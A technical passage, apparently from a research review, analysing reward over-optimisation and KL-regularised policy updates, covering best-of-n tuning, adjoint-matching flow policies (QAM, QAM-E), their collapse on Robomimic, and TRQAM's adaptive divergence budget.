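The safe amount of divergence also varies between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model at divergences where a smaller and a larger model did not immediately collapse. It also found that a well-tuned KL penalty kept training stable at a learning rate where a bonus for randomness failed. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), with KL penalties of several strengths, the gold score rose only while the policy stayed near its starting point. A method that estimated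 which answers the reward model could score reliably let the policy move further without over-optimising.

Changing λ during training can help, but the result depends on how λ is changed as well as on its final value. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules. The first divides the original λ by i in round i. The second keeps λ fixed but measures divergence from the previous round's policy. If every round reached its optimum, both would give the same policy, because tilting by exp(r/λ) i times is the same as tilting once by exp(ir/λ). In practice, the first schedule beat a fixed λ and the second did better still, so real training can stop well short of the ideal tilt.

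Some developers now leave out the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two successful examples from 2025, both in training reasoning models, and at least one used rule-based rewards. A rule that checks the final answer leaves less room for error than a learned score, so these successes are weak evidence against using a penalty with learned reward models. The paper itself objects that a KL limit does not correct a wrong reward, because the policy still maximises that reward within the limit.

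### Choosing n or β from data

A designer who can obtain some true scores can estimate where the peak lies. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure does this using proxy and true scores for one sample of answers. It can choose n for best-of-n, or β for soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). For soft best-of-n, it looks for the β at which the covariance between the true score and the answer's rank falls to zero. This is the stopping condition from the previous section, with ranks in place of raw scores.

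The procedure relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n or β rises. The theorem is stated too broadly, since it allows quality to depend on the score in any way. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Average quality then rises from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.39 at n = 2, falls to 0.03 at n = 30 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, which may be common in practice.

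Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where the gold score under plain best-of-n fell at high n, soft best-of-n with a tuned β reached the peak and stayed there. For proxies where more optimisation always lowered the gold score, the best β was zero. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise found that when best-of-n over-optimises, some finite β does better at the same n.

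Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, applied the same selection to simulated robots. A fixed policy proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. They deliberately added errors to this simulator, either noise in the positions of objects or an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly. Across 60 tasks, increasing the proposals from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for an accurate simulator. Results worsened on some tasks, such as handing over a can of soda, where success fell from 50 per cent with five proposals to 10 per cent with 75. However, Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect, and each soda figure comes from only ten attempts.

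Counting individual decisions gives better evidence of selection. Khattar and colleagues saved sets of 75 proposals made under position noise and applied a rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The rule picked a movement that was actually unsafe 95 times when it could choose from only the first five proposals in each set, and 161 times when it could choose from all 75.

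Soft best-of-n raised safe completion by about four percentage points for each of the two arm errors and by one point for position noise. With 600 attempts per setting, four points is only about one and a half standard errors. These gains came at β = 16 for the weak arm, 8 for the strong arm and 2 for position noise, so the right temperature may depend on the kind of error as well as its size.

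## Training a flow policy on the critic's gradient, and its collapse on Robomimic

Best-of-n selection uses only the critic's scores for finished actions. If none of the proposals is good, the scores don't show how to improve them. A neural-network critic also has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action raises the score fastest. QAM trains a flow policy on this gradient. This makes fuller use of the critic, but the gradient can be badly wrong even when the critic's scores are nearly right.

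### From the finished action back through the flow

The critic trains only on finished actions, so its gradient is unreliable at the unfinished actions a flow policy produces along the way. Li and Levine therefore take the gradient at the finished action and use it to calculate how each earlier step should change. This technique, adjoint matching, comes from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' work on fine-tuning generative models.

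Let t run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action), and let x_t be the partly formed action at time t. Write v₀ for the base policy's velocity field and v for the one in training. Each update begins by sampling an action from the current policy with extra noise. With ten steps of size h = 0.1, each step is

x_{t+h} = x_t + h(2v(x_t, t) − x_t/t) + √(2h(1 − t)/t) z,

where z is fresh random noise. The doubled velocity and the −x_t/t term compensate for the noise, so the finished actions have the same distribution as those of the ordinary flow, apart from the error of taking finite steps.

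The program then computes the critic's gradient at the finished action a and multiplies it by the inverse temperature:

g₁ = β∇Q(a).

It carries this gradient back one step at a time with the "lean adjoint" equation,

g_{t−h} = g_t + h Jᵀ g_t.

Here J is the Jacobian of 2v₀(x_t, t) − x_t/t, a table of how much each coordinate of that expression changes with each coordinate of x_t. The result, g_t, estimates how a small change in x_t would affect the final score if the base policy completed the action.

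Finally, the program adjusts v to reduce the loss

L = Σ_t ‖2(v(x_t, t) − v₀(x_t, t))/σ_t − σ_t g_t‖², with σ_t = √(2(1 − t)/t).

For a single path, the loss is zero when v = v₀ + ((1 − t)/t) g_t. When many paths pass through the same point, the v that minimises the loss uses the average of their gradients. Li and Levine's g has the opposite sign, which changes nothing else. The critic trains alongside the policy by temporal-difference learning, and the next action in its targets comes from the flow being fine-tuned.

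QAM multiplies Jacobians of the base policy and treats each g_t as a fixed regression target, so an unstable v cannot directly magnify its own training gradient. A more obvious method would differentiate the final score through all ten sampling steps, back to the weights of v, which multiplies ten Jacobians of v itself. If each one tripled the gradient, together they would multiply it by 59,049, and every update would change the Jacobians again.

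Li and Levine tested this choice by restoring the full calculation, which is equivalent to differentiating through the noisy sampler. This version averaged 35 per cent success on the 50 OGBench tasks, compared with 44 per cent for QAM. Using the critic's gradient at all made a larger difference. A method with the same ideal policy, which reweighted recorded actions by the critic's values without using its gradient, averaged 8 per cent.

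### Why the optimum is the exponential tilt

The lean equation leaves out terms that are zero at the optimum, so it has the same optimum as the original control problem. That problem is to maximise the average of βQ(a) minus a penalty for changing the velocity field from v₀ to v. The penalty at each moment is 2‖v − v₀‖²/σ_t². By Girsanov's theorem, the total penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over noisy paths.

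The identity that proved the tilt optimal for single actions also applies to whole paths. Among paths that start from a given noise point x₀, the best policy multiplies each path's base probability by exp(βQ(a))/Z(x₀), where Z(x₀) is the average of exp(βQ(a)) over the base policy's paths from x₀. In an ordinary flow, x₀ determines the finished action a, so Z(x₀) would equal exp(βQ(a)) and the path probabilities would not change. QAM adds so much noise near t = 0 that the finished action is independent of x₀. Z is therefore the same for every starting point, and the finished actions follow the exponential tilt, π₀(a) exp(βQ(a))/Z.

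A one-dimensional example confirms this. Suppose the base policy's actions are normally distributed with standard deviation s = 0.2, the critic's slope is 0.5 everywhere, and β = 10. The gradient starts at g₁ = 5. For a normal distribution, the backward equation has an exact solution, which multiplies g₁ by ts²/((1 − t)² + t²s²).

| Time t | Gradient g_t | Correction to the velocity |
|---|---|---|
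| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The corrected velocity field produces a bell curve of the same width with its centre 0.2 higher. The exponential tilt moves the centre by the same amount, since β × slope × s² = 10 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.2.

The guarantee applies once training has minimised the loss for a given critic, but it does not cover how difficult that minimum is to reach.

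### Small errors with steep slopes

The limits on policy change in Lemma 1 and its tighter versions depend on the error in the critic's values, but QAM's policy update uses only the critic's slopes. Suppose the critic's error for a one-dimensional action a is ε sin(ka). The value error is at most ε, but the slope error is εk cos(ka), which reaches εk. Doubling k therefore doubles the largest slope error without changing the largest value error.

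In the bell-curve example, such an error with ε = 0.02 and k = 100 changes the slope by up to 2, four times the true slope, and about 42 per cent of sampled gradients point the wrong way. The exact tilt hardly changes, because with βε = 0.2 the error can move at most a tenth of the policy's probability.

The regression can still find this tilt, because it averages gradients over many sampled actions and the upward and downward slopes cancel. However, it takes about 800 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true slope, whereas one sample is enough with an exact critic. Rapidly varying errors therefore make training slow and erratic, even where they barely affect the policy it would eventually reach.

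Temporal-difference learning does little to prevent such errors, because it fits the critic's values at recorded actions and doesn't directly train its gradient. A continuous state rarely recurs exactly, so the data usually contain only one action per state, and the network has to infer the gradient from similar states. On Robomimic, the policy chooses five movements at a time, each described by seven numbers, so the gradient has 35 components. The lift dataset has about 31,000 recorded steps for learning them.

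Li and Levine call the reliance on gradients a "double-edged sword", warning that training may become unstable when the critic is ill-conditioned, for example when its slope is very steep or changes abruptly. To counter this, they clip large gradients during training, and they suggest that a method combining the critic's values with its gradients might be more robust.

### QAM-E and the tuned temperatures

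QAM also struggles when the base policy almost never takes the best actions. Li and Levine's variant QAM-E addresses this with a second network that edits the flow's action. Each coordinate of an action runs from −1 to 1, and the edit can shift it by at most a set amount. The edit network maximises the critic's score plus a bonus for randomness. QAM-E uses the edited actions both to control the robot and to compute the critic's targets. A low β restrains the flow but not the edits.

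Li and Levine tuned both methods by trying each setting on two tasks per domain, with four random seeds.

| OGBench domain | QAM: β | QAM-E: β | QAM-E: largest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ant maze, giant | 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
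| Two cubes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three cubes | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |

For both methods, the tuned β lies between 1 and 10 except on the four-by-four puzzle, where it is 30 for QAM and 0.1 for QAM-E. QAM succeeded in 0 per cent of attempts at this puzzle, so its high β is not evidence that a strong tilt helps. QAM-E succeeded in 39 per cent, presumably mostly because of its edits of up to 0.9, which β does not control.

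The tuned β is also hard to predict from one domain to the next. QAM's is higher in the large ant maze than in the giant one, while QAM-E's is lower. With so few tuning runs, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Li and Levine measured sensitivity to β by rerunning QAM-E on one task from each domain with β at 0.1, 0.3, 3 and 10 times its tuned value, using 12 seeds. β mattered more than the other settings they varied. A low β can also hurt performance by leaving the policy too close to its base, so sensitivity alone is not evidence of over-optimisation. But anyone applying the method to a new task has to search for β, and a search range copied from another task may miss the right value.

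### The collapse on Robomimic

The difficulty critic-based methods have on Robomimic is not specific to QAM. In 2021, well before QAM, BCQ and CQL failed to beat plain imitation on the six-operator data, and they used neither flow policies nor adjoint matching.

The data are probably part of the problem. The six operators demonstrated each task in different ways, and because they were all trying to succeed, the recordings contain no deliberate mistakes for the critic to learn from. OGBench's datasets are larger and less purposeful, and some add strong random noise to the actions. When Li and Levine ran QAM-E on a noisy version of the three-cube tasks without retuning it, its performance fell only slightly, while all but one of the comparison methods failed completely. Random noise adds the results of many slightly different actions to the data, which may help a critic learn slopes.

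Dong and colleagues used Robomimic as a stress test. Because staying close to human demonstrations usually helps, they moved the search towards lower values of β, which keep the policy closer to its base. They tried six values for QAM, from 0.01 to 3, and eight settings of QAM-E, combining β values from 0.03 to 1 with edits of up to 0.03 or 0.1. They ran each of the 14 settings with eight seeds on each task.

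On the can task, the loss of both methods rose above 10²⁰ during training, and the success rate fell from over 80 per cent to near zero. At most settings on this task, the loss grew by 10 to 25 orders of magnitude and success collapsed. Lift was similar, and the loss grew by 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. On square, the loss grew steadily but much less. TRQAM, which adjusts its penalty during training, stayed stable on all three tasks.

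Gradient clipping was on throughout, but clipping can slow a policy's drift without stopping it. It limits the gradient used to update the policy's weights and leaves the loss and the critic's slopes unchanged. If a few samples in a batch have very large gradients, they still determine the direction of the clipped update. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales its steps, so a weight typically moves by up to about the learning rate, here 0.0003, at each update. A million updates in a consistent direction could move it by 300.

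### What the temperature explains

Dong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the error amplification in Lemma 1, but a loss of 10²⁰ means that at least one of the lemma's assumptions has failed. Either the velocity field is far from its regression target, so the policy is not an exact tilt, or the critic's gradients have become enormous, so it is no longer realistic to assume that the critic's value errors are small.

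The temperature account also predicts that a low enough β prevents the collapse. "Most" of QAM's six settings collapsed, meaning at least four, and only three have a β above 0.1, so at least one collapsed at 0.1 or below. The same holds for both methods combined, since at least eight of the 14 settings collapsed and only seven have a β above 0.1. In that count, though, the low-β collapses could all be from QAM-E, whose edits β does not restrain.

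The best-performing values of β were not consistently low either. For QAM, the best β was 1 on lift, 0.3 on can and 0.1 on square. For QAM-E, it was 1, the highest value tried, on all three tasks, combined with the smaller edit. Dong and colleagues chose these settings by their whole learning curves, including online practice, so some may still have been unstable for part of training. But if a high β were the main problem, the lowest values should have done best, especially on lift, where plain imitation already succeeds almost every time.

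One can calculate how much damage a correctly trained tilt could do at a low β. Suppose the critic's scores for the base policy's actions differ by at most S in any state. The log-ratio between the tilt and the base policy then spans at most βS, and by Hoeffding's lemma the divergence is at most (βS)²/8 per decision. A Robomimic episode has 100 decisions, so the total is at most 12.5(βS)². Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the divergence. The chance of success can therefore change by at most

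2.5βS.

A fall of 80 percentage points requires S to be at least 3.2 at β = 0.1, and at least 32 at β = 0.01. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, true values never differ by more than 1, so a critic with such a wide range of scores has errors larger than any true difference. If each step before completion instead gives a reward of −1, as in OGBench's mazes, true values can differ by more than 100, and even β = 0.01 could produce a strong tilt. Whether a given β is low therefore depends on the critic's scale, which QAM does not keep fixed.

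The growth of the loss is harder to explain by temperature alone. For a given critic gradient, the critic's part of the loss is proportional to β², so lowering β from 3 to 0.01 reduces that part by a factor of 90,000, or about five orders of magnitude. The loss grew by 10 to 25 orders of magnitude, so something other than β must have changed during training.

### Where the growth could come from

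A bounded value error can in theory have any slope, but in a computer numerical precision limits how steep it can be. For the critic's slope alone to produce a loss of 10²⁰, the gradient has to reach roughly 10¹⁰. With β at most 3 and a value error of at most 1, the sine-wave error would need k to be in the billions. Its waves would then be a few billionths wide, which is narrower than the gap of about 60 billionths between standard 32-bit numbers just below 1. So if the critic's slope caused the loss, the critic's values must have grown enormously too.

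The backward equation could also magnify a moderate gradient. In the bell-curve example, the gradient never exceeds about 1.2 times its starting size if the base policy has a standard deviation of at most 1. It can grow more when the data contain several ways of doing a task. Midway between two clusters of actions, a small push can decide which cluster the flow ends in, and the backward equation then enlarges the gradient.

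Measurements on working policies suggest that this enlargement is not typical. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon et al., 2026) reports that the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the flow in OGBench maze and manipulation tasks, and that multiplication by t can replace the backward equation. These measurements are averages over OGBench policies, so they do not rule out extreme cases on Robomimic. However, the base flow on Robomimic does not change during fine-tuning. It could magnify gradients greatly at unfamiliar points, but the steady growth would still require the policy to keep moving to worse points.

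Bootstrapping may be a simpler cause of the growth. The policy moves to actions where the critic's score rises steeply, and the inflated values of those actions enter the critic's targets, which can make the slopes steeper still. In the earlier model of an overrated action, such an error grows without limit once each round produces a larger error than it started with.

This would also explain why lowering β gives so little protection. If the critic's gradient keeps doubling at a constant rate, lowering β from 3 to 0.01 delays the same effect on the policy by about eight doublings, whereas the gradient takes about 33 doublings to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰. This comparison favours the bootstrapping explanation because it leaves out that a lower β should also weaken the feedback.

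Bootstrapping cannot be the whole cause, because TRQAM's critic also bootstraps from the policy's actions and TRQAM's training remained stable. The feedback seems to require a policy that can keep following the critic as the critic's errors grow. A fixed β allows this because the policy moves further as the critic's scale increases.

QAM's policy update has worked without this feedback in a large robot experiment. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the update to improve a single policy for 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. Its critic estimates how values are distributed among the recorded actions in each state and uses a high-value part of that distribution in the training targets, so the targets never depend on the critic's score for a new action from the policy. Average success reached 95 per cent. The robots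 also kept collecting new experience, including failures and human corrections, and the policy started from a large pretrained model. Any of these differences from Robomimic could have kept training stable.

Results from OGBench are evidence against bootstrapping as the cause. Dong, Yoon and colleagues tried a similar critic, trained only on recorded actions, on the three- and four-cube tasks, where their simplified gradient performed poorly. It helped very little, while lowering the critic's values at the policy's own actions helped much more. Removing the policy's actions from the targets stops errors from feeding back, but it does not make the critic's slope correct at the actions where the policy update uses it. These results do not rule out bootstrapping as the cause of the Robomimic collapse, because the OGBench runs also limited the policy's divergence, and their problem was poor performance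 rather than an exploding loss.

Two more experiments would narrow down the cause. Recording the critic's values alongside the loss would show whether those values grew before the policy failed. Training QAM on Robomimic with a frozen critic would remove the feedback while leaving β, the data and the backward equation unchanged. If the loss still exploded, the policy update would be at fault. If it stayed bounded, bootstrapping would also be needed to explain the collapse.

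## Replacing a fixed temperature with a limit on divergence

How far a fixed β moves the policy depends on how widely the critic's scores vary. The earlier bell-curve formula for the divergence from the base policy,

KL ≈ β² Var(Q̂)/2,

where Var(Q̂) is the variance of the scores over the base policy's actions, also holds approximately for other scores while β is small. If every score doubles, the same β therefore gives four times the divergence.

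The spread of the scores differs between tasks and changes during training. A new critic typically gives similar scores to all actions in a state. As it learns, the scores spread out, and a fixed β moves the policy further. If bootstrapping then inflates the scores, the policy moves further still, which may be how QAM collapsed on Robomimic. TRQAM instead sets a KL budget κ and adjusts the penalty weight λ to keep to it. If every score grew tenfold, λ would eventually grow tenfold too, and the policy would end up where it was.

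### One β, several divergences

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of β using three sets of points in the plane: eight clusters, a "swiss roll" and a spiral. They trained QAM at several values of β and recorded its divergence from the base flow over the whole sampling path, a measure explained below.

| Path KL under QAM | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
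| Eight clusters | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 3.38 | 4.59 |
| Swiss roll | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 2.95 | 7.92 |
| Spiral | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.97 | 4.27 |

The divergence barely changes between β = 0.1 and β = 1, then rises steeply. Dong and colleagues conclude that one cannot predict from β how far the policy will move.

Within a single dataset, β is a reasonable guide to divergence once training error is taken into account. By the formula above, an exact tilt at β = 1 would have about 100 times the divergence of one at β = 0.1. The measured divergence barely rises over that range, which suggests that most of it at low β is training error, because the retrained velocity field never matches the base field exactly. For the eight clusters, subtracting the value at β = 0.1 leaves 0.09 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 3, an elevenfold increase where the formula predicts ninefold. But the same β can give very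 different divergences on different datasets, and their order can change with β. The swiss roll's divergence is a third of the spiral's at β = 1 and nearly twice the spiral's at β = 30.

### Measuring divergence along the sampling path

Computing the divergence between two flow policies' finished actions requires the probability of each action, which is expensive to calculate. TRQAM instead adds up the path penalty from QAM's control problem over the sampler's steps. Given the same point x_t, each policy draws the next point from a bell curve with variance hσ_t² in every direction, and the centres of the two curves differ by 2h(v − v₀). For two bell curves of equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. Each step therefore contributes

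2h‖v − v₀‖²/σ_t²,

and the path KL is the average total over sampled paths. QAM's loss already needs v − v₀ at every step, so the estimate adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

A change in velocity adds most to the divergence at late steps, because the noise is smallest there. With ten steps, the squared velocity difference has a weight of 0.01 at t = 0.1, 0.1 at t = 0.5 and 0.9 at t = 0.9. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the tilt moved a bell curve by one standard deviation, which is a divergence of exactly 0.5. The ten-step sum for the same velocity correction is 0.48, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the last two steps.

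The path KL is also an upper limit on the KL of the finished actions. To see why, split a path into its final action and the route to that action. The divergence splits in the same way:

path KL = KL of the final actions + average KL between the routes to the same action.

The last term cannot be negative, so a budget on the path KL also limits the final KL. For the exact tilt it is zero, because the tilt reweights paths only according to their final actions. Any gap between the two KLs beyond measurement error is therefore a sign that training has not reached the tilt.

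The gap can be large. On mixtures of bell curves in 2, 8 and 16 dimensions, Dong and colleagues found a final KL between 44 and 99 per cent of the path KL. In their planar tests it was sometimes lower:

| TRQAM: path KL / final KL | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1.5 | κ = 2.5 | κ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clusters | 0.47 / 0.45 | 1.50 / 0.86 | 2.38 / 2.25 | 2.59 / 1.64 |
| Swiss roll | 0.50 / 0.27 | 1.52 / 1.02 | 2.64 / 2.02 | 2.72 / 0.63 |
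| Spiral | 0.74 / 0.34 | 1.49 / 1.45 | 2.38 / 1.64 | 3.15 / 2.18 |

The path KL follows the budget κ fairly well on all three datasets, much better than it follows β. The final KL is less predictable. On the swiss roll, for example, raising the budget from 2.5 to 3.5 reduced the final KL from 2.02 to 0.63. Setting κ limits how far the finished actions can move but doesn't determine the actual distance.

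Small budgets can also be impossible to meet. The path KL was 0.74 on the spiral with a budget of 0.5, and 1.45 in the 16-dimensional test. Training error may explain this, since QAM's divergence on the spiral was already 0.58 at the lowest β. A stronger penalty cannot remove divergence caused by training noise rather than by the critic.

### How the update works

The update for λ follows from a limit derived earlier. Any policy within the budget satisfies

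E_π[Q̂] ≤ λ log Z + λκ

for every positive λ. The λ that fits the budget makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The slope of the right-hand side with respect to λ is κ minus the divergence of the tilt at that λ. Moving against the slope gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(KL − κ)),

where η is a step size. If the policy has moved too far, λ rises and strengthens the penalty. If the policy has some of its budget left, λ falls. Optimisation textbooks call this projected dual descent.

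The derivation uses the divergence of the best policy for the current λ and a fixed critic, but TRQAM uses the divergence of its current policy, while the policy, the critic and λ all change at the same time. The update still moves λ in the right direction, but the divergence may exceed the budget at some steps.

Dong and colleagues start with λ = 1, use η = 0.01 and keep λ between 0.01 and 100. They smooth the KL estimate to reduce noise, weighting the newest batch by 0.1 and the previous smoothed value by 0.9. Suppose κ = 0.5, the smoothed estimate is also 0.5, and the next three batches give KL estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2.

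| Update | New estimate | Smoothed estimate | Change in λ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 | | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.540 | +0.0004 | 1.0004 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.566 | +0.0007 | 1.0011 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.529 | +0.0003 | 1.0014 |

After three updates, the penalty has risen by about 0.14 per cent. The third update still raises the penalty because the smoothed value is above the budget, even though the newest estimate is well below it.

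λ rises faster the further the divergence is above the budget κ. If the divergence stayed at 1.5, λ would double within 100 updates and reach its cap of 100 after 9,900. λ falls more slowly, because the divergence cannot be below zero. The largest possible fall per update is 0.005 with κ = 0.5, and 0.001 with κ = 0.1, a budget used on Robomimic. With κ = 0.1, falling from 100 back to 1 would take at least 99,000 updates.

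Because β = 1/λ, the same change in λ has a larger effect on β when λ is small. Adding 0.005 to a λ of 1 lowers β by about 0.5 per cent, but adding it to a λ of 0.02 lowers β by 20 per cent, from 50 to 40. A large step size could therefore be harmful. Dong and colleagues found lower success on OGBench with η = 0.1, and attributed it to λ changing too much in response to each estimate.

### How closely TRQAM keeps to its budget

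To test the tracking, Dong and colleagues set κ = 0.5 on one task from each OGBench domain, with two seeds per task. The average path KL was between 0.498 and 0.501 in every domain. At a typical training step it was 5.0 per cent away from the budget, and at 95 per cent of steps it was within 12.7 per cent. The three-cube task had the largest deviations, with a 95th percentile of 17 per cent.

The close match of the averages follows largely from the update rule. Every change in λ equals η times the excess over the budget. Adding up N updates gives

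average excess = (final λ − initial λ)/(ηN),

provided that λ never reaches either of its limits. Over a million updates, a rise from 1 all the way to 100 would require an average excess of only 0.0099. Any policy that responds to λ well enough to keep it between its limits must therefore have an average close to κ. The 5.0 per cent figure is better evidence of control, because it also measures the swings around the average. It uses the smoothed estimate, though, so it leaves out some of the variation between batches.

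Designers can also change the budget during training. For the giant ant maze, Dong and colleagues set the budget κ to 0.5 offline and raised it to 3 when online practice began, so the robot could explore more. The path KL moved to the new level almost immediately.

### TRQAM as QAM with an adaptive temperature

Dong and colleagues present λ as part of the sampling process rather than as an ordinary penalty in the loss. Their printed formulas also let us describe TRQAM more simply, as QAM with a β that changes during training.

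Let G_t be the result of carrying the critic's gradient ∇Q̂(a) back to time t, before any multiplication by β. The backward equation is linear, so QAM's gradient at time t is βG_t and its loss is

L_QAM(β) = Σ_t ‖2(v − v₀)/σ_t − βσ_tG_t‖².

TRQAM starts from ∇Q̂(a) without a β, but replaces σ_t in the loss with σ_t/√λ:

L_TRQAM = Σ_t ‖2√λ(v − v₀)/σ_t − σ_tG_t/√λ‖².

Taking √λ out of each term gives

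L_TRQAM = λ Σ_t ‖2(v − v₀)/σ_t − σ_tG_t/λ‖² = λ L_QAM(1/λ).

For a given critic and set of sampled paths, the two losses therefore have the same minimum when β = 1/λ. The extra factor of λ changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. Adam largely cancels a constant factor, although changes in λ can still affect how often gradient clipping applies.

This equivalence is an inference from the printed losses, not from the agent's code, which could scale the terms differently. It agrees with the project's web page, where Dong and colleagues write that λ "effectively acts as the inverse of β". Their example commands for the released software set QAM's inverse temperature to 3 and TRQAM's KL budget to 0.5 for the same three-cube task.

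The main theorem of Dong and colleagues is consistent with this reading. They write the change in drift as (σ_t/√λ)u, where u is called the control, and prove that

path KL = E[∫‖u‖² dt]/(2λ).

With u held fixed, a larger λ makes the divergence smaller. But the network learns v, and the change in drift is 2(v − v₀). Substituting u = 2√λ(v − v₀)/σ_t cancels λ and gives

path KL = E[∫2‖v − v₀‖²/σ_t² dt].

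Changing λ therefore does not change the current policy. The noise in the sampler is also the same for every λ. The policy changes only when training on the new loss changes v.

The theorem shows that λ is the exact weight on path divergence in the objective, which is what dual descent needs. The web page makes the stronger claim that the realised KL is "an exact function of λ", which is true of the best policy for a given critic but not of a policy still in training.

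In the Robomimic experiments, λ cannot exceed 100, so by this equivalence TRQAM's β never falls below 0.01, the lowest value Dong and colleagues tried for QAM. TRQAM therefore never restrained the policy more strongly than QAM did at β = 0.01. Its advantage over QAM at higher values of β could come from lowering β when the policy began to drift. But if QAM also collapsed at β = 0.01, a lower temperature cannot be the full explanation.

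TRQAM's loss stayed bounded on all three Robomimic tasks, so the critic's gradients must have stayed moderate too. When the path KL is small, v is close to v₀, and the loss is roughly Σσ_t²‖G_t‖²/λ. Even with λ at its cap of 100, a critic gradient of 10¹⁰ would have produced an enormous loss. The moderate gradients support the feedback explanation of QAM's collapse.

### Adding a penalty to QAM's loss

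Dong and colleagues compared TRQAM with a more familiar design, which keeps QAM's loss at a fixed β, adds λ times the estimated path KL, and updates λ by the same rule as TRQAM. They call this design an external penalty and describe TRQAM's use of λ as internal.

On Robomimic's lift and can tasks with κ = 0.1, TRQAM kept to its budget, while the external version's divergence rose well above it and success declined. Dong and colleagues report overshoots at all six budgets they tried, from 0.01 to 1.5, but show the sizes only in graphs. They describe the external version as stable compared with QAM in the main text, but say in the appendix that it only partly prevents the collapse.

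They explain the difference by the structure of the two methods. The external penalty has to compete with the critic's gradient in the loss, so a strong gradient can override it, whereas the internal λ acts through the sampling process. But the same competition takes place inside TRQAM's loss. Write D for the estimated path KL and expand the squares, leaving out terms that do not depend on v. With ten steps, the losses become

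TRQAM: 20λD − 4Σ_t (v − v₀)·G_t

QAM with the external penalty: (20 + λ)D − 4β₀Σ_t (v − v₀)·G_t,

where β₀ is QAM's fixed inverse temperature. Both losses contain a penalty on the same divergence and a push along the same gradient. The external version is therefore also QAM with an adaptive temperature, given by

β = β₀/(1 + λ/20).

The table assumes β₀ = 1.

| λ | β in TRQAM | β with the external penalty |
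|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

TRQAM can change β by a factor of 10,000 over the allowed range of λ, while the external version can change it only by a factor of six. When λ is at its cap, the external version behaves like QAM with a fixed β of 0.17. It would need λ = 1,980 to bring β down to 0.01.

The overshoot suggests that the external λ reached its cap. As calculated above, an average excess of more than 0.0099 over a million updates would raise λ from 1 to 100. With a divergence of 0.3 and a budget of 0.1, λ would reach the cap in 49,500 updates, about 5 per cent of the offline phase. After that, the external version could not strengthen its penalty however far the policy moved.

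This account assumes that the external version had the same cap and step size, which Dong and colleagues list among the settings common to most methods. It also depends on the scale of the loss. If the code averages the loss over the ten steps instead of summing it, the external penalty can lower β by a factor of 51. If the penalty uses the smoothed KL estimate, as in the paper's formula, only a tenth of each new estimate affects the gradient, and the factor falls to 1.5 for the summed loss. In every case the external version has much less control over β than TRQAM.

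The experiment therefore shows that TRQAM's way of using λ works better at these settings, but not that the penalty has to be inside the sampling process. Setting β₀ = 1 and multiplying D by 20(λ − 1) instead of λ would make the external loss identical to TRQAM's, apart from terms that do not affect training. Running the external version with this weight, or with a much higher cap and step size, would separate the effect of where the penalty is applied from that of its size.

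### What a budget cannot detect

A fixed KL budget, like a fixed β, cannot both exploit an accurate critic and protect against an inaccurate one, because divergence does not measure accuracy. The budget gives the same β for two critics whose scores have the same spread, even if one critic is right and the differences between the other's scores are all error.

In the earlier example, the base policy chooses a bad action once in a thousand attempts, and the critic rates that action 0.5 and every other action 0. With a budget of 0.1, the bad action's share can rise to at most 3.7 per cent. This holds even if the critic's rating of it rises to 500, where a fixed β of 1 would make the policy choose it every time. The limit does protect against large errors. But if the critic overrates the action by only 0.05, the update lowers λ until the policy has used its whole budget, and the share again reaches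 3.7 per cent. At β = 1, the same error would have left the share at about 0.1 per cent.

This matters at the start of training. In their released software, Dong and colleagues skip critic training during the imitation phase, so offline training begins with an untrained critic and a policy equal to its base. The divergence is zero at first, so λ falls. With κ = 0.5, λ could fall from 1 to 0.01 in about 200 updates if the policy did not move. The method therefore pushes the policy to follow the critic before the critic has learned much. The budget limits the damage, and the policy can recover later because the base policy remains the reference.

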